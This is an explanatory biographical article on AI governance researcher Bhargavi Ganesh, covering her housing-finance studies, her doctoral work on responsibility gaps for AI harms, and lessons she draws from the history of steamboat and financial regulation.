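# Bhargavi Ganesh's career, from housing finance research to AI governance

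## Education, posts and collaborators

Bhargavi Ganesh is a researcher in AI governance, the study of the rules and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. She studies who should be held responsible when an AI system injures someone or treats them unfairly, and how governments, professions and organisations can assign that responsibility. In 2026 she was a postdoctoral researcher at the Wharton School, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania. She had previously researched housing and consumer finance in the United States, then completed a doctorate at the University of Edinburgh.

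The central idea in this work is the responsibility gap. Ganesh (2024), in *Policy Approaches for Building a Responsible Ecosystem*, uses the term for outcomes that harm society but for which nobody faces consequences. For example, police might arrest the wrong person because facial recognition software picked the wrong photograph. The officers relied on the software, but the vendor had warned them that matches can be wrong. The vendor had in turn built the software on a model that another company gave away for free. The officers, the vendor and the company that supplied the model could each blame someone else for the harm to the arrested person.

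The example also shows the problem of "many hands", the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people and organisations contributed to an outcome. The problem is much older than AI, and Ganesh treats it as one regulators have dealt with before.

Ganesh divides the possible remedies into top-down and bottom-up governance. Top-down governance consists of rules and oversight from governments and regulators, such as licences and inspections. Bottom-up governance consists of rules and practices that organisations and professionals develop for their own use of a technology, as when a hospital committee decides which diagnostic software its doctors may use. In *About Me*, the biography on her website, she describes her doctoral research as a study of the trade-offs between the two. She says she aims to connect public policy research on governance with ethical research on responsibility.

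### Economics, housing and public policy

Ganesh studied economics at New York University from 2012 to 2016, with a minor in mathematics and environmental science. The dates of all her degrees come from her website. Her senior thesis on flood insurance on the US East Coast examined how people perceive the risk of a catastrophe and how to reform the insurance. She had an undergraduate research grant for it, according to the author notes in an Urban Institute (2019) report on millennial homeownership that she co-wrote. She also wrote for student publications on news and policy.

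During or after her degree, Ganesh interned in finance, where she worked on the research, underwriting and surveillance of housing investments, which means judging an investment's risk before the money goes out and monitoring it afterwards. She then joined the Urban Institute, a nonprofit policy research organisation in Washington, as a research analyst in its Housing Finance Policy Center. Laurie Goodman, who had spent 30 years as an analyst and research manager on Wall Street, co-directed the centre and wrote with her. Ganesh was probably there by 2017, since her name is on a report about barriers to homeownership that the institute published that year.

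She also worked for government institutions before her doctorate, according to *Bhargavi Ganesh*, a Purdue University biography from her time as a graduate affiliate there. The university does not name the institutions, but says she used statistics and data science in these years to measure how consumer finance policies affected marginalised groups.

From 2018 to 2020 Ganesh took a taught master's degree in computational analysis and public policy at the University of Chicago. Her research still concerned borrowers and consumers, but at about this time it began to cover algorithms. *Bhargavi Ganesh*, a Centre for Technomoral Futures biography from the start of her doctorate, lists housing policy as her earlier subject and the challenge that automated decisions in the financial sector pose for consumer protection as her more recent one.

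### The doctorate at Edinburgh

Ganesh began her doctorate in September 2021. The degree is in informatics, Edinburgh's name for computer science and related fields, but her project was also based at the Centre for Technomoral Futures, which researches the ethics of data and AI. The centre is part of the Edinburgh Futures Institute, the university's institute for interdisciplinary work. The centre opened in August 2020 with a ten-year gift from the investment firm Baillie Gifford, according to Data-Driven Innovation's *EFI launches Centre for Technomoral Futures*. The firm had pledged £5 million for a professorship, a senior research fellowship and up to 18 doctoral students, according to Data-Driven Innovation's *£5m gift supports bid to ensure digital benefits work for all*.

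Ganesh held one of these studentships. In a report on its first two years, the Centre for Technomoral Futures names her as a Baillie Gifford student and says her scholarship was a contribution in kind to a much larger grant for research on the governance of autonomous systems. The university had therefore outlined the topic before it chose the student. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *EFI to fund PhD studentship for £3.2m project on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* described the task as mapping the legal, ethical and computational factors that developers and regulators must consider, then helping to build a "responsibility framework" from them.

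The framework was meant to connect moral, legal, professional, organisational and causal notions of responsibility. Someone can be responsible in one of these senses but not in another. For example, an engineer may cause a failure without being legally liable for it, and a company may have to pay for an accident for which none of its employees is morally to blame.

The institute had planned for the philosopher Shannon Vallor to be the main supervisor and the roboticist Subramanian Ramamoorthy the second, but Ganesh's supervisors were Vallor and Stuart Anderson of the School of Informatics. Anderson is a computer scientist who studies the dependability of computer systems, including how they fail inside the organisations that use them. Vallor moved from the United States to Edinburgh in February 2020 to take up the Baillie Gifford chair and direct the new centre. On a professional profile,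 Vallor describes research on how new technologies reshape human moral and intellectual character, and a current project on responsibility gaps in autonomous systems. The project, *Making Systems Answer*, had a budget of £690,000, according to Edinburgh Innovations' *Ensuring Responsible Governance of AI and Autonomous Systems*.

Ganesh and her supervisor Vallor wrote a handbook chapter on the philosophy of responsibility, and she worked with her other supervisor, Anderson, on a study of AI governance in radiology departments. All three wrote a paper on steamboat accidents, which won a Best Paper Award at the We Robot conference in 2022.

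Ganesh's doctorate was first titled *A Responsibility Framework for Governing Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, which closely follows the advertised studentship and also appears in a Scottish AI Summit speaker biography. The Centre for Technomoral Futures gives the later title as *Who's Responsible Anyway?*, with a subtitle about putting bottom-up and top-down approaches to "governance innovation" in context. The aim had shifted from constructing one framework to comparing the arrangements that governments, organisations and professions already use or are trying out. The word "innovation" reflects Ganesh's view that a system of governance needs the same cycle of design, testing, revision and evaluation as any other invention.

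The centre had estimated that the project would end in August 2025. The University of Edinburgh records that the thesis was examined in January 2026, with Lachlan Urquhart of its law school as an examiner. Edinburgh Law School's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Governance and Regulation* lists Urquhart as a co-investigator on the research project to which the studentship belonged.

While working on her thesis, Ganesh was also a training fellow at Edinburgh's Centre for Data, Culture and Society, where she developed course materials in data science and AI ethics for graduate students in the humanities. In October 2022 she and Joe Noteboom led a workshop on interdisciplinary research for doctoral students in AI ethics. She served on the programme committee of the 2023 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, one of the main venues for research on the social effects of algorithms.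 The same year she and Aditya Singh gave a talk in Tokyo about responsibility in the supply chains of data and AI. They focused on data brokers, companies that collect and resell personal information, mostly about people who have never dealt with them.

Ganesh was affiliated with the Governance and Responsible AI Lab at Purdue, in Indiana. This led to a third regular collaboration, with Daniel Schiff of Purdue, whom she lists in *Publications* as a co-author of the radiology study.

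### The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme

The large grant behind the studentship came from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. UKRI put £33 million into a programme called Trustworthy Autonomous Systems. It defined autonomous systems broadly, as technologies from software to robots that can make decisions with varying degrees of human control, and learn and change their behaviour. The programme had a central hub and research groups at different universities, called nodes. UKRI announced six of the nodes in 2020, each with one theme: functionality, resilience, trust, verifiability, security, or governance and regulation.

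Ramamoorthy led the Governance and Regulation node from Edinburgh, with £3.2 million and partners at King's College London, Nottingham, Heriot-Watt, Glasgow and Sussex. The University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh to lead £3.2 million project into the Governance and Regulation* (2020) gives the clearest explanation of why the node is needed, using the example of an aircraft's autopilot. The autopilot flies the plane for long stretches, but much of the regulation depends on a pilot who anticipates what might happen and can take over at any time. Rules for automated systems in general also assume that a person is in charge. As software makes more of the decisions, that assumption gets weaker and it becomes less clear who is liable, so a responsibility gap can open even when no one has broken a rule.

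According to the TAS Governance Node, formal and informal governance frameworks have to be designed alongside the systems they apply to. Its members wanted to build tools that help regulators and developers gather evidence about how systems fail, and to follow real cases through the regulatory process from start to finish. The node's *Research* lists the areas for these cases as mobility (for instance, drones that fly beyond their operator's sight), medical screening and diagnosis, and social care. The node planned to spend 24 months developing the framework and tools, then 18 months trying them with outside partners and regulators.

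The University of Edinburgh's *Research projects within AIAI* (2024) dates the node from 1 November 2020 to 31 October 2024, but Horizon's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* gives its end date as April 2024. The two planned phases total 42 months, which would end at the end of April 2024, so the October date may reflect an extension.

Ganesh's part in the node is known mainly from her biographies. Purdue University reports that she worked with scholars of law, policy, sociology, computer science and philosophy to apply ideas from ethics and policy to case studies of medical AI and autonomous vehicle design. The Centre for Technomoral Futures adds that she co-organised a workshop for the wider programme and that her doctoral research informed the node's work. It is hard to say more precisely which of the node's results are hers. The medical work is easier to follow than the vehicle work because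 she later conducted her own interviews in hospitals.

### Work for governments

During the doctorate, Ganesh also spent time close to policymaking. The best documented example is a fellowship from January to May 2023 with Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID), a programme that brings arts and humanities researchers into work on responsible AI. The Arts and Humanities Research Council is funding BRAID from 2022 to 2028, and its partners are the BBC and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI. Ganesh used the fellowship to write a report on what AI policymakers can learn from the regulation of earlier technologies. The report was published in July 2024 but describes the situation in March 2023, before the European Union had adopted its AI Act.

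The biographies differ on which ministry the work was for. Purdue University names the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and Design Informatics' *BRAID x IDI Hybrid Seminar* names the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The report credits a research programme at the Department for Culture, Media and Sport. The biographies probably differ because the British government moved digital policy from the culture ministry to the new science and technology department in February 2023, in the middle of the fellowship. The culture ministry paid for the research, and the report carries the usual notice that its findings are not government policy.

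Ganesh also spent six months as an intern in the AI assurance team of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. This British government unit, which later became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, advised on the responsible use of data and AI. Assurance means checking that an AI system does what its makers claim and demonstrating this to others, for example through audits or certificates. The team was a useful place to work for someone interested in bottom-up governance, because a government can encourage such checks while leaving companies and professional bodies to carry them out. The sources for the internship and its length are her biographies and the centre where she studied.

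Her work with the American government is less well documented. According to Money Management International's *Dr. Bhargavi Ganesh, PhD*, she advised the US AI Safety Institute on strategic policy priorities while she was a doctoral student. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The Centre for Technomoral Futures also mentions policy engagements with UK and US government departments, but does not name the American ones. The claim about the institute therefore rests on one biography, which gives no date and does not describe her advice.

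### Wharton and Money Management International

After Edinburgh, Ganesh moved to Philadelphia. The Wharton Accountable AI Lab lists her as a postdoctoral researcher, and her own website places her in Wharton's Department of Legal Studies and Business Ethics. The lab studies how organisations can develop and use AI responsibly, how legislators and courts regulate it, and what ethical questions it raises, including how to allocate responsibility. Kevin Werbach, a technology policy scholar who once worked at the Federal Communications Commission, leads the lab. Its co-lead, Rory Van Loo, is a law professor who studies the regulation of consumer-facing businesses. He was on the team that set up the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for products such as mortgages and credit cards. According to her Money Management International biography, the only source for these duties,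 Ganesh leads several projects at the lab and is developing ways to teach AI ethics, law and policy together.

Money Management International is a national nonprofit for credit counselling whose staff help people in debt to budget and repay what they owe. On 9 July 2026 it announced a Financial Wellbeing AI Lab to test technology in real counselling sessions and turn the results into advice for other nonprofits and counsellors (Money Management International, 2026). Ganesh sits on the lab's first advisory council, for 2026–2027. The post takes her back to borrowers, whom she studied at the start of her career, and partly to housing, since the federal housing department certifies the charity to counsel people on buying, renting and keeping a home.

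## Statistical research on housing and consumer finance

At the Urban Institute, Ganesh helped measure who in the United States owns a home and what it costs them to borrow for one. The longest of these studies, *Millennial Homeownership* (Choi, Zhu et al., 2018), examined why people born between 1981 and 1997 owned fewer homes than earlier generations had at the same age, and what policymakers could do about it. Ganesh was the fourth of five authors, with Jung Choi, Jun Zhu, Laurie Goodman and Sarah Strochak. They do not state who did which part, so the findings belong to the group.

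### Why young Americans owned fewer homes

In 2015, 37.0% of millennial household heads aged 25 to 34 owned their home. The rate had been 45.4% for Generation X in 2000 and 45.0% for baby boomers in 1990. Among all household heads aged 18 to 34, the rate fell from 39.3% in 1990 to 32.2% in 2015. These figures exclude young adults who live with their parents, a group that grew from 26.0% to 35.5% of the age group over the same period.

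The authors took these rates from the census and from the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey by the Census Bureau. To find out how much of the fall came from changes in who the young householders were, they recalculated the 2015 rate with the population mix of an earlier year:

hypothetical rate = sum over all groups of (share of households in 1990 × homeownership rate in 2015)

Race and ethnicity provide an example that readers can check. White households fell from 76.1% of young households in 1990 to 59.9% in 2015. In 2015, 39.6% of young white households owned their home, compared with 27.2% of Asian, 24.6% of Hispanic and 13.4% of Black households. Multiplying each 2015 rate by the group's 1990 share gives 30.1 percentage points for white households, 0.7 for Asian, 2.2 for Hispanic and 1.6 for Black. These add up to 34.6%, and other households bring the total to 34.8%.

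The actual rate was 32.2%, so the change in racial mix accounts for 2.6 of the 7.1 points lost since 1990, or a little over a third. The rest of the fall happened within the groups. The calculation takes the gaps between groups as given and does not explain them, so it does not show that diversity lowers homeownership.

The authors did the same for education and marriage:

| Characteristic kept at its earlier mix | 2015 rate with the 1990 mix | 2015 rate with the 2000 mix |
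| --- | --- | --- |
| Race and ethnicity | 34.8% | 33.2% |
| Education | 31.3% | 30.3% |
| Marital status | 37.2% | 35.2% |
| None (actual rate) | 32.2% | 32.2% |

The decline in marriage is the largest factor lowering millennials' homeownership rate. Married people are much more likely to buy homes, and the married share of young household heads fell from 52.3% to 38.5%. But millennials are more educated, which should have raised their homeownership rate slightly.

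These effects can't be added together because the groups overlap. A change in the racial mix, for example, also changes how many people are married. Choi and colleagues therefore ran a logit regression, which estimates how the probability of a yes-or-no outcome changes with one characteristic while the others stay the same. They used 2.8 million household records from 1990 to 2015. Marriage raised the probability of owning a home by 17.9 percentage points, and having a child raised it by 6.2 points. Black households were 14.9 points less likely to own than white households with the same income, education, family situation and immigration status, and Hispanic households were 9.2 points less likely. With these characteristics held equal, the 2015 homeownership rate was only 1.7 points below the 1990 rate, but 4.3 points below the 2000 rate.

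A change in attitude may explain some of the remaining decline. Among white married parents aged 25 to 34 who earned over $100,000, homeownership fell by 2.8 percentage points between 1990 and 2015, and the authors suggest that the 2008 crisis made this generation less confident that a house builds wealth. This is a guess based on the decline that other factors leave unexplained, since census data do not cover attitudes. House prices could also explain it, because educated millennials moved to cities such as San Francisco and New York, where builders add few homes when demand rises.

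Getting a mortgage also became harder. The median credit score of borrowers rose from 695 in January 2000 to 733 in January 2015, while three-quarters of millennials scored 721 or lower in 2016. Rent left many of them with little to save. By 2015, 49.0% of young renting households spent more than 30% of their income on rent, up from 38.4% in 1990.

About 36% of millennials owed education debt, twice the share of Generation X. In a separate survey of household finances, young people with more of this debt were less likely to own a home. The paper puts the effect at 0.15 percentage points for each 1% increase in debt, which is probably too high. Read the same way, its table would make minority households 54 percentage points less likely to own a home than white households, which is impossible because only about 40% of young white households own one. The numbers look like raw logit coefficients,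 which measure changes in the logarithm of the odds. If so, the effect of debt on the probability of owning a home is at most a quarter of the stated size. It is more certain that the effect is negative. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, cited in the paper, attributed to education debt between 11% and 35% of the fall in homeownership among people aged 28 to 30 from 2007 to 2015.

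### Parents who own homes

The paper also compares homeownership among young adults whose parents owned a home with that among those whose parents rented. It uses the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has followed the same American families since 1968, so researchers can link grown children to their parents. Between 2005 and 2015, 31.7% of young household heads whose parents owned a home were homeowners themselves, compared with 14.4% of those whose parents rented.

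Part of this 17-point gap exists because the children of owners differ in other ways. The gap was 10.9 points among people of the same age, sex, income, education and family situation, and 8.4 points among those who were also of the same race. About 84% of white parents owned a home and 48% of Black parents did, and median parental wealth was roughly $230,000 for white families and $11,000 for Black families. A racial gap in homeownership in one generation can therefore help to produce a gap in the next. The 8.4 points may still include the effect of gifts towards a deposit, because parental wealth and parental ownership were tested in separate regressions.

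### What the authors recommended

Choi and colleagues made four kinds of recommendation:

- Teach personal finance in schools, colleges and online, and tell renters how small a down payment can be. Almost 40% of people who did not own a home thought they needed more than 20% of the price, though many federally insured loans require 5% or less.
- Use financial technology to shorten the mortgage application, which averaged more than 800 pages, and pay for better computer systems at the Federal Housing Administration, which insures many first-time buyers' loans.
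- Judge borrowers on more information, such as rent and utility payments and income from second jobs. In a trial with eight affordable housing providers, reporting rent to a credit bureau raised the scores of 79% of tenants and lowered those of 7%.
- Loosen zoning and land-use rules so that builders can add homes where supply is tight.

Better Mortgage, an online lender, paid for the study. The Urban Institute's policy is that funders do not determine its findings, but one of the study's recommendations favours Better Mortgage's line of business.

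The paper did not test any of these measures. For example, a finance course might raise homeownership, since 43.2% of millennials who correctly answered three questions about finance owned a home, compared with 27.4% of the others. But the gap doesn't establish this, because people may also learn about finance by buying a house, and those who know more about it also earn more.

Similarly, surveys can show how large a gap is, whether it is growing and what tends to go with it, but not who is responsible for it. Discrimination by lenders could produce the 14.9-point difference between Black and white households, but so could smaller inheritances or weaker credit records, which that regression left out. Choosing between these explanations would require looking at how lenders make their decisions.

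### Down payments and manufactured homes

Ganesh also co-wrote an earlier study, *Barriers to Accessing Homeownership* (Goodman, McCargo et al., 2017), which described three obstacles: down payments, strict credit standards and high prices. The study found 2,144 programmes that help buyers with a down payment. In the 20 metropolitan areas examined, between 28% and 52% of the home loans made in 2016 could have qualified for this help, but many renters had never heard of it. Freddie Mac, which buys mortgages from lenders, and Down Payment Resource, which supplied the programme data, funded the study.

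Ganesh's contribution is easier to identify in *Challenges to Obtaining Manufactured Home Financing* (Goodman and Ganesh, 2018), a short paper with only one co-author. Manufactured homes are built in factories and are among the cheapest homes in the country. Most buyers finance them with chattel loans, which treat the home as movable property, like a car. These loans cost more than mortgages and carry fewer consumer protections.

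Federal loan records did not identify which loans were chattel loans, so Goodman and Ganesh inferred the loan type from the lender. They assumed that lenders who dealt almost only in manufactured homes made chattel loans, and that lenders who rarely dealt in them made mortgages. On average, the specialists charged 5.61 percentage points above the standard mortgage rate and the general lenders charged 1.20 points above it, a difference of about 4.4 points. On an $80,000 loan over 20 years, that difference comes to about $2,600 a year. They warn that chattel borrowers could not all save this much by switching to mortgages, because they have lower incomes and probably weaker credit.

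Many manufactured-home buyers who took out chattel loans may not have needed them. About 72% of buyers who borrowed also owned the land under their home, which is the main condition for a mortgage in most states, but owners had registered only 19% of new homes as real estate. The difference suggests that up to 53% of borrowers might have qualified for a mortgage but took the more expensive chattel loan. Some had good reasons, such as lower property tax or land that belonged to the whole family. But most new homes are first registered as personal property, owners have to supply documents to change that, and chattel lenders often operate where the homes are sold. Goodman and Ganesh suggested that states make it cheaper and faster to change the registration. Their follow-up, *More Mortgages for Manufactured Housing Mean More Affordable Housing* (2018), argues that building more of these homes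 could ease the housing shortage.

The paper on chattel loans is the closest of her housing studies to her later work on AI governance, because it links a cost to a specific rule that a government could change. But the 53% figure is an upper limit, and nobody had tried the reform.

### Automated decisions about credit

Before her doctorate, Ganesh broadened her research from housing to consumer finance, including automated decisions. Her biographies list no publications from this later work, so its subject is clearer than its findings.

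Suppose a woman applies for a car loan. The lender uses another company's model to turn several hundred details about her into a single score, and her score is too low. The loan officer sees only the score, so he ticks the reason that seems most likely on a standard form, "insufficient income". In fact, her score was low because of several recent changes of address, which belong to someone else with the same name. She takes a second job and applies again, but she is refused again and never learns that there is a mistake to correct.

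The woman is a decision subject, meaning that a system makes a decision about her but she does not use it herself. The case is also one of many hands, because the lender can blame the model, the model's developer can blame the data, and the data supplier did not refuse anyone a loan.

American law partly addresses this problem. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the main reasons or explain how to request them. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that the lender must also name any credit bureau or similar company whose report contributed to the refusal. The woman could then ask that company for her file and find the wrong addresses.

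In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied this duty to algorithms, telling lenders that they must give specific reasons even when a model is too complex for them to identify those reasons easily. According to a legal commentary on JD Supra, this holds even if the lender bought the model from someone else. A year later, the CFPB (2023) added that lenders may not do what the loan officer did and tick a reason on its sample form that is not the real one.

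The bureau has since withdrawn this guidance. On 12 May 2025 it withdrew 67 documents, according to the National Consumer Law Center (2025). The 2022 circular is on the bureau's list of *Withdrawn Guidance*, and the accounting firm Forvis Mazars (2025) lists the 2023 one. The withdrawal did not end the duty, which comes from the Act and from Regulation B, the rules that implement it. Lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court, according to the National Consumer Law Center.

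In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B, with effect from 21 July. Its *Final Rule* (2026) kept the duty to give reasons but changed other protections. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, the Act no longer covers disparate impact under the new rule. Disparate impact occurs when a practice looks neutral but harms a protected group, such as a racial minority. Such claims usually start with statistics on gaps between groups, the kind of evidence Ganesh had helped to produce. Now that these claims are more limited, applicants depend more on the reasons lenders give.

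More data about borrowers can help some people get credit, but it can also lead to unfair lending. In 2018 Ganesh and her co-authors wanted lenders to consider rent payments, so that people with thin credit records could qualify. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies that lead to unfair lending, PYMNTS reported. A model may infer an applicant's race from such records even when race is not included in its data.

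Regulators have not settled who inside a bank should be responsible for its AI models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued a framework for reviewing AI in 2026. The campaign group Better Markets objected that the framework does not cover models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group also said the framework omits a basic principle of bank supervision, that directors and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks.

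Colorado is going further than the federal rules. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from 1 January 2027, banks there will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data the AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes. The woman refused a car loan would see the wrong addresses, but she could not tell from the data alone which of several hundred details had counted against her.

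## Arguments from philosophy and the history of regulation

Researchers can use statistics to show that lenders refuse one group more often than another, but not to determine who is answerable to that group. Ganesh took up that question at Edinburgh. In a chapter of *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Responsibility* (2023), Vallor and Ganesh treat responsibility as a practice of "social care" that people with power owe to those vulnerable to that power.

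### Responsibility as care

Philosophers have usually thought that a person is responsible for an action only if she knew what she was doing and had control over it. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a problem for this view. Their makers cannot foresee everything the machines will do, so blaming the makers seems unfair, and a machine cannot take the blame because it is not a moral agent. Matthias called the result a responsibility gap.

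Vallor and Ganesh agree that today's AI tools cannot bear responsibility. But these tools give organisations new powers to do things for people and to them, and the usual moral and legal practices do not fit these powers. They think responsibility is something people build in response to each other's vulnerability, rather than a fact to discover about someone or a list of conditions to meet. Societies have had to build it before, and the chapter gives steamboat engineering, consumer finance and environmental governance as examples.

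Suppose a council uses software to decide which families lose a housing benefit, and the software makes a mistake that no one could have foreseen. There may be no one to blame. On the care account, the council still owes the families a working way to appeal and an official who must handle the appeal, because it has power over them and they cannot opt out.

*Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* cites the philosopher Christian List's suggestion that AI systems could themselves be responsible, as organisations are. But unlike companies, current AI systems own nothing they could use to pay damages.

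Vallor later developed the idea of vulnerability in *Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant, 2024), which Ganesh did not co-write. Vallor and Vierkant argue that a lack of knowledge and control cannot be what is special about AI, because people often lack both. For example, a doctor who misses a diagnosis may not know why she missed it. But she has to face her patient, and she could lose her reputation or her job. In their view, this exposure makes people learn to act more responsibly. If software makes the diagnosis and a clinician only checks samples of its results, nobody is exposed to the patient in that way.

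### Whether there is a gap at all

Maximilian Kiener, who edited the handbook, thinks AI creates the opposite problem. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), he argues that many people are responsible when AI causes harm.

He starts with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an explanation and an acknowledgement of his part in it. Kiener concludes that a person must answer for a harm if two things are true:

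1. The person caused the harm or contributed to it.
2. The person had a duty to guard against that kind of harm.

Neither condition requires fault. Kiener applies them to a self-driving car. Carol wrote software that speeds the car up when the road looks clear, and it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, but Carol and Dan both contributed and both had a duty to guard against crashes. So did the testers, the safety consultants and the people who designed the warning display. All of them must answer for the crash, and none is excused because others were also involved.

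Kiener admits that this abundance is a problem too. Nobody can question everyone who worked on a car, and it would be unjust to pick out a few of them arbitrarily.

One objection is that owing an explanation is weaker than deserving blame, so a gap in blame remains. Kiener replies that a lack of blame is a gap only if people need blame, and that they may not need it once those who cause harm reliably answer for it. If the answers reveal that someone was at fault, blame can follow. This is the less convincing part of his case, because a family that loses a parent in the crash could hear many sincere explanations and still not know who will support them financially.

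Kiener's argument is a stronger objection to Matthias than to Ganesh. Ganesh defines a responsibility gap in terms of consequences, and forty responsible people can all escape consequences by blaming each other. Governments can also address Kiener's dilemma by specifying in law who must answer for an accident before it happens, so that nobody has to choose arbitrarily afterward.

Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, proposes splitting the concept of a responsibility gap into two, one for cases where it is hard to find out who is to blame and one for cases where the wrong people have control. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Better records help identify who made a mistake, but they do not help a police officer who has to rely on software that only its vendor can inspect.

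### What steamboats can teach AI regulators

Vallor and Ganesh claim that societies have closed such gaps before. Ganesh, Anderson and Vallor examined one historical case, American steamboats, in their prize-winning 2022 paper *If It Ain't Broke Don't Fix It*.

Steamboat boilers often exploded. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, describe what the federal government tried, usually just after a disaster:

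- **Research.** An explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people in 1830. The government then paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study boilers, and its researchers blew some up in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water in a boiler turned into explosive hydrogen.
- **A weak law.** In 1838 the *Moselle* exploded and killed 151 people. Congress required inspections that year but set no criteria for them. Boat owners paid the inspector $5 a visit, which was his only income from the work. The law also treated an explosion as initial evidence of negligence, but few victims sued.
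- **A stronger law.** In 1852 Congress created a federal inspection service, paid for by the government. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They also licensed engineers and pilots.

Ganesh and her co-authors infer that regulation takes trial and error, so AI rules need not be right the first time. According to the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *CTMF PhD student receives Best Paper award at We Robot 2022 conference*, they also think the steamboat case supports independent government auditors and perhaps licences for AI. They see differences between countries' AI rules as a chance to learn, just as Britain drew on American steamboat rules and the United States borrowed engineering standards from Britain and France. In a later seminar, listed by Design Informatics, Ganesh argued against the fear that imperfect regulation will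 suppress innovation.

The analogy depends on whether the laws worked. Langlois and colleagues estimated explosions and deaths per mile travelled on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860 and found that the 1838 law had no measurable effect. The 1852 law was much more effective. Averaging their yearly figures shows that deaths per million person-miles fell by about 70%, from 0.096 in the eight years up to 1852 to 0.028 in the eight years after.

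Some of that fall would have happened anyway, since explosions per person-mile had already dropped by about 80% from the late 1820s to about 1850 as builders improved their boilers and pumps. Langlois and colleagues therefore projected the earlier trend forward and compared it with what happened. Explosions per person-mile were 77% below the projection in 1853 and 42% below it in 1860. New safety equipment that spread just before 1852 may explain part of the difference. Langlois and colleagues also suggest that government research may have saved more lives than the inspections did.

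This evidence supports the idea that a failed law can lead to a good one, but Congress took 14 years to replace the 1838 law. The figures cover only boiler explosions, and they end before the *Sultana* exploded in 1865, killing more than 1,700 people. Congress tightened the system again in 1871.

The James Madison Institute (2026), a think tank, draws a different lesson from steamboats. In its account, people first used the technology, then measured its harms, and then governed it. It thinks AI policy should follow the same order. The early fall in explosions fits this view, but the further fall after 1852 suggests that more people would have died if the government had waited for the industry to improve.

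Software errors can also be harder to notice than boiler explosions. Everyone in a river town knew when a boat had exploded, but the woman whose loan application failed because of someone else's addresses did not know that anything had gone wrong. Regulators can learn only from errors they find out about, and Ganesh devoted much of her next project to that problem.

### Five regulated fields

That project was the report she wrote during her BRAID fellowship. In it Ganesh uses structured, focused comparison, a method in political science that asks the same questions of several historical cases. She asks why governments acted, who objected and what tools they used. Her table covers five fields in Britain, shown here in shortened form:

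| Field | Laws | Objections | Main tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steamboats | Steam Navigation Acts, 1846 and 1851 | Accidents are isolated; owners will take less care if officials take over | Accident records, inspections, certified engineers, compulsory insurance |
| Civil aviation | Air navigation rules, 1919 | Rules will hold back new aircraft | Accident investigations, registered aircraft, licensed pilots |
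| Medicines | Acts of 1941 and 1968 | Newspapers will lose advertising | Licences to make and sell drugs, labels, limits on advertising |
| Air pollution | Clean Air Act, 1956 | A 1936 law is enough; smokeless fuel may run short | Monitoring, smoke control areas, rules on chimney height |
| Finance | Financial Services Act, 2012 | Rules are costly; banks will leave London | Licences, inspections, bans on products |

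None of these governments got the rules right on the first attempt, and Parliament has rewritten drug law many times. Governments also had to sort good information from bad. After early boiler explosions, engineers disagreed about the cause, the blasts had often destroyed the evidence, and newspapers printed myths. Ganesh sees the same confusion about AI, where companies exaggerate what their products can do and researchers disagree about why those products fail.

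Governments ended up with a lasting system of regulation in all five of the chosen fields, so the table cannot show how often a bad first law stays in place. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, for example, limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament did not raise the speed limit until 1896, long after lighter vehicles had made the old limit absurd.

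Ganesh recommends reusing several of these tools to regulate AI. Governments could register AI systems, as the Netherlands had begun to do for those used by public bodies, and license the riskiest systems and the people who operate them. They could also punish false advertising, which matters more when buyers cannot inspect the product.

Her most specific proposal is for adverse event reporting, the systematic recording of accidents and harms so that a regulator can find patterns. Some regulators already collected reports about AI in their own sectors, but Ganesh wanted one body to record them all. This would help when the same faulty model causes a wrongful arrest and a rejected job application, because without a central record the police regulator and the employment regulator would each see only one case.

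### Lessons from finance

Ganesh had studied mortgages before she studied AI, and several of her warnings come from financial regulation. The first concerns how to divide the work. Before the 2008 crisis, the Financial Services Authority supervised British finance. The 2012 Act replaced it with three bodies:

- The Financial Policy Committee watches for risks to the financial system as a whole.
- The Prudential Regulation Authority checks that individual banks and insurers are sound.
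- The Financial Conduct Authority protects consumers, and can ban products and investigate business practices.

Three regulators can address different problems, though critics complained that the arrangement was too complicated. A bank can be financially sound and still cheat its customers, and every bank can look safe on its own while they all rely on the same bad model. AI has similar layers. A hospital's diagnostic tool might pass its own tests while hundreds of hospitals depend on the same underlying model. The Financial Conduct Authority also regulates the business practices of firms that another body licenses, which makes it harder for a firm to escape oversight.

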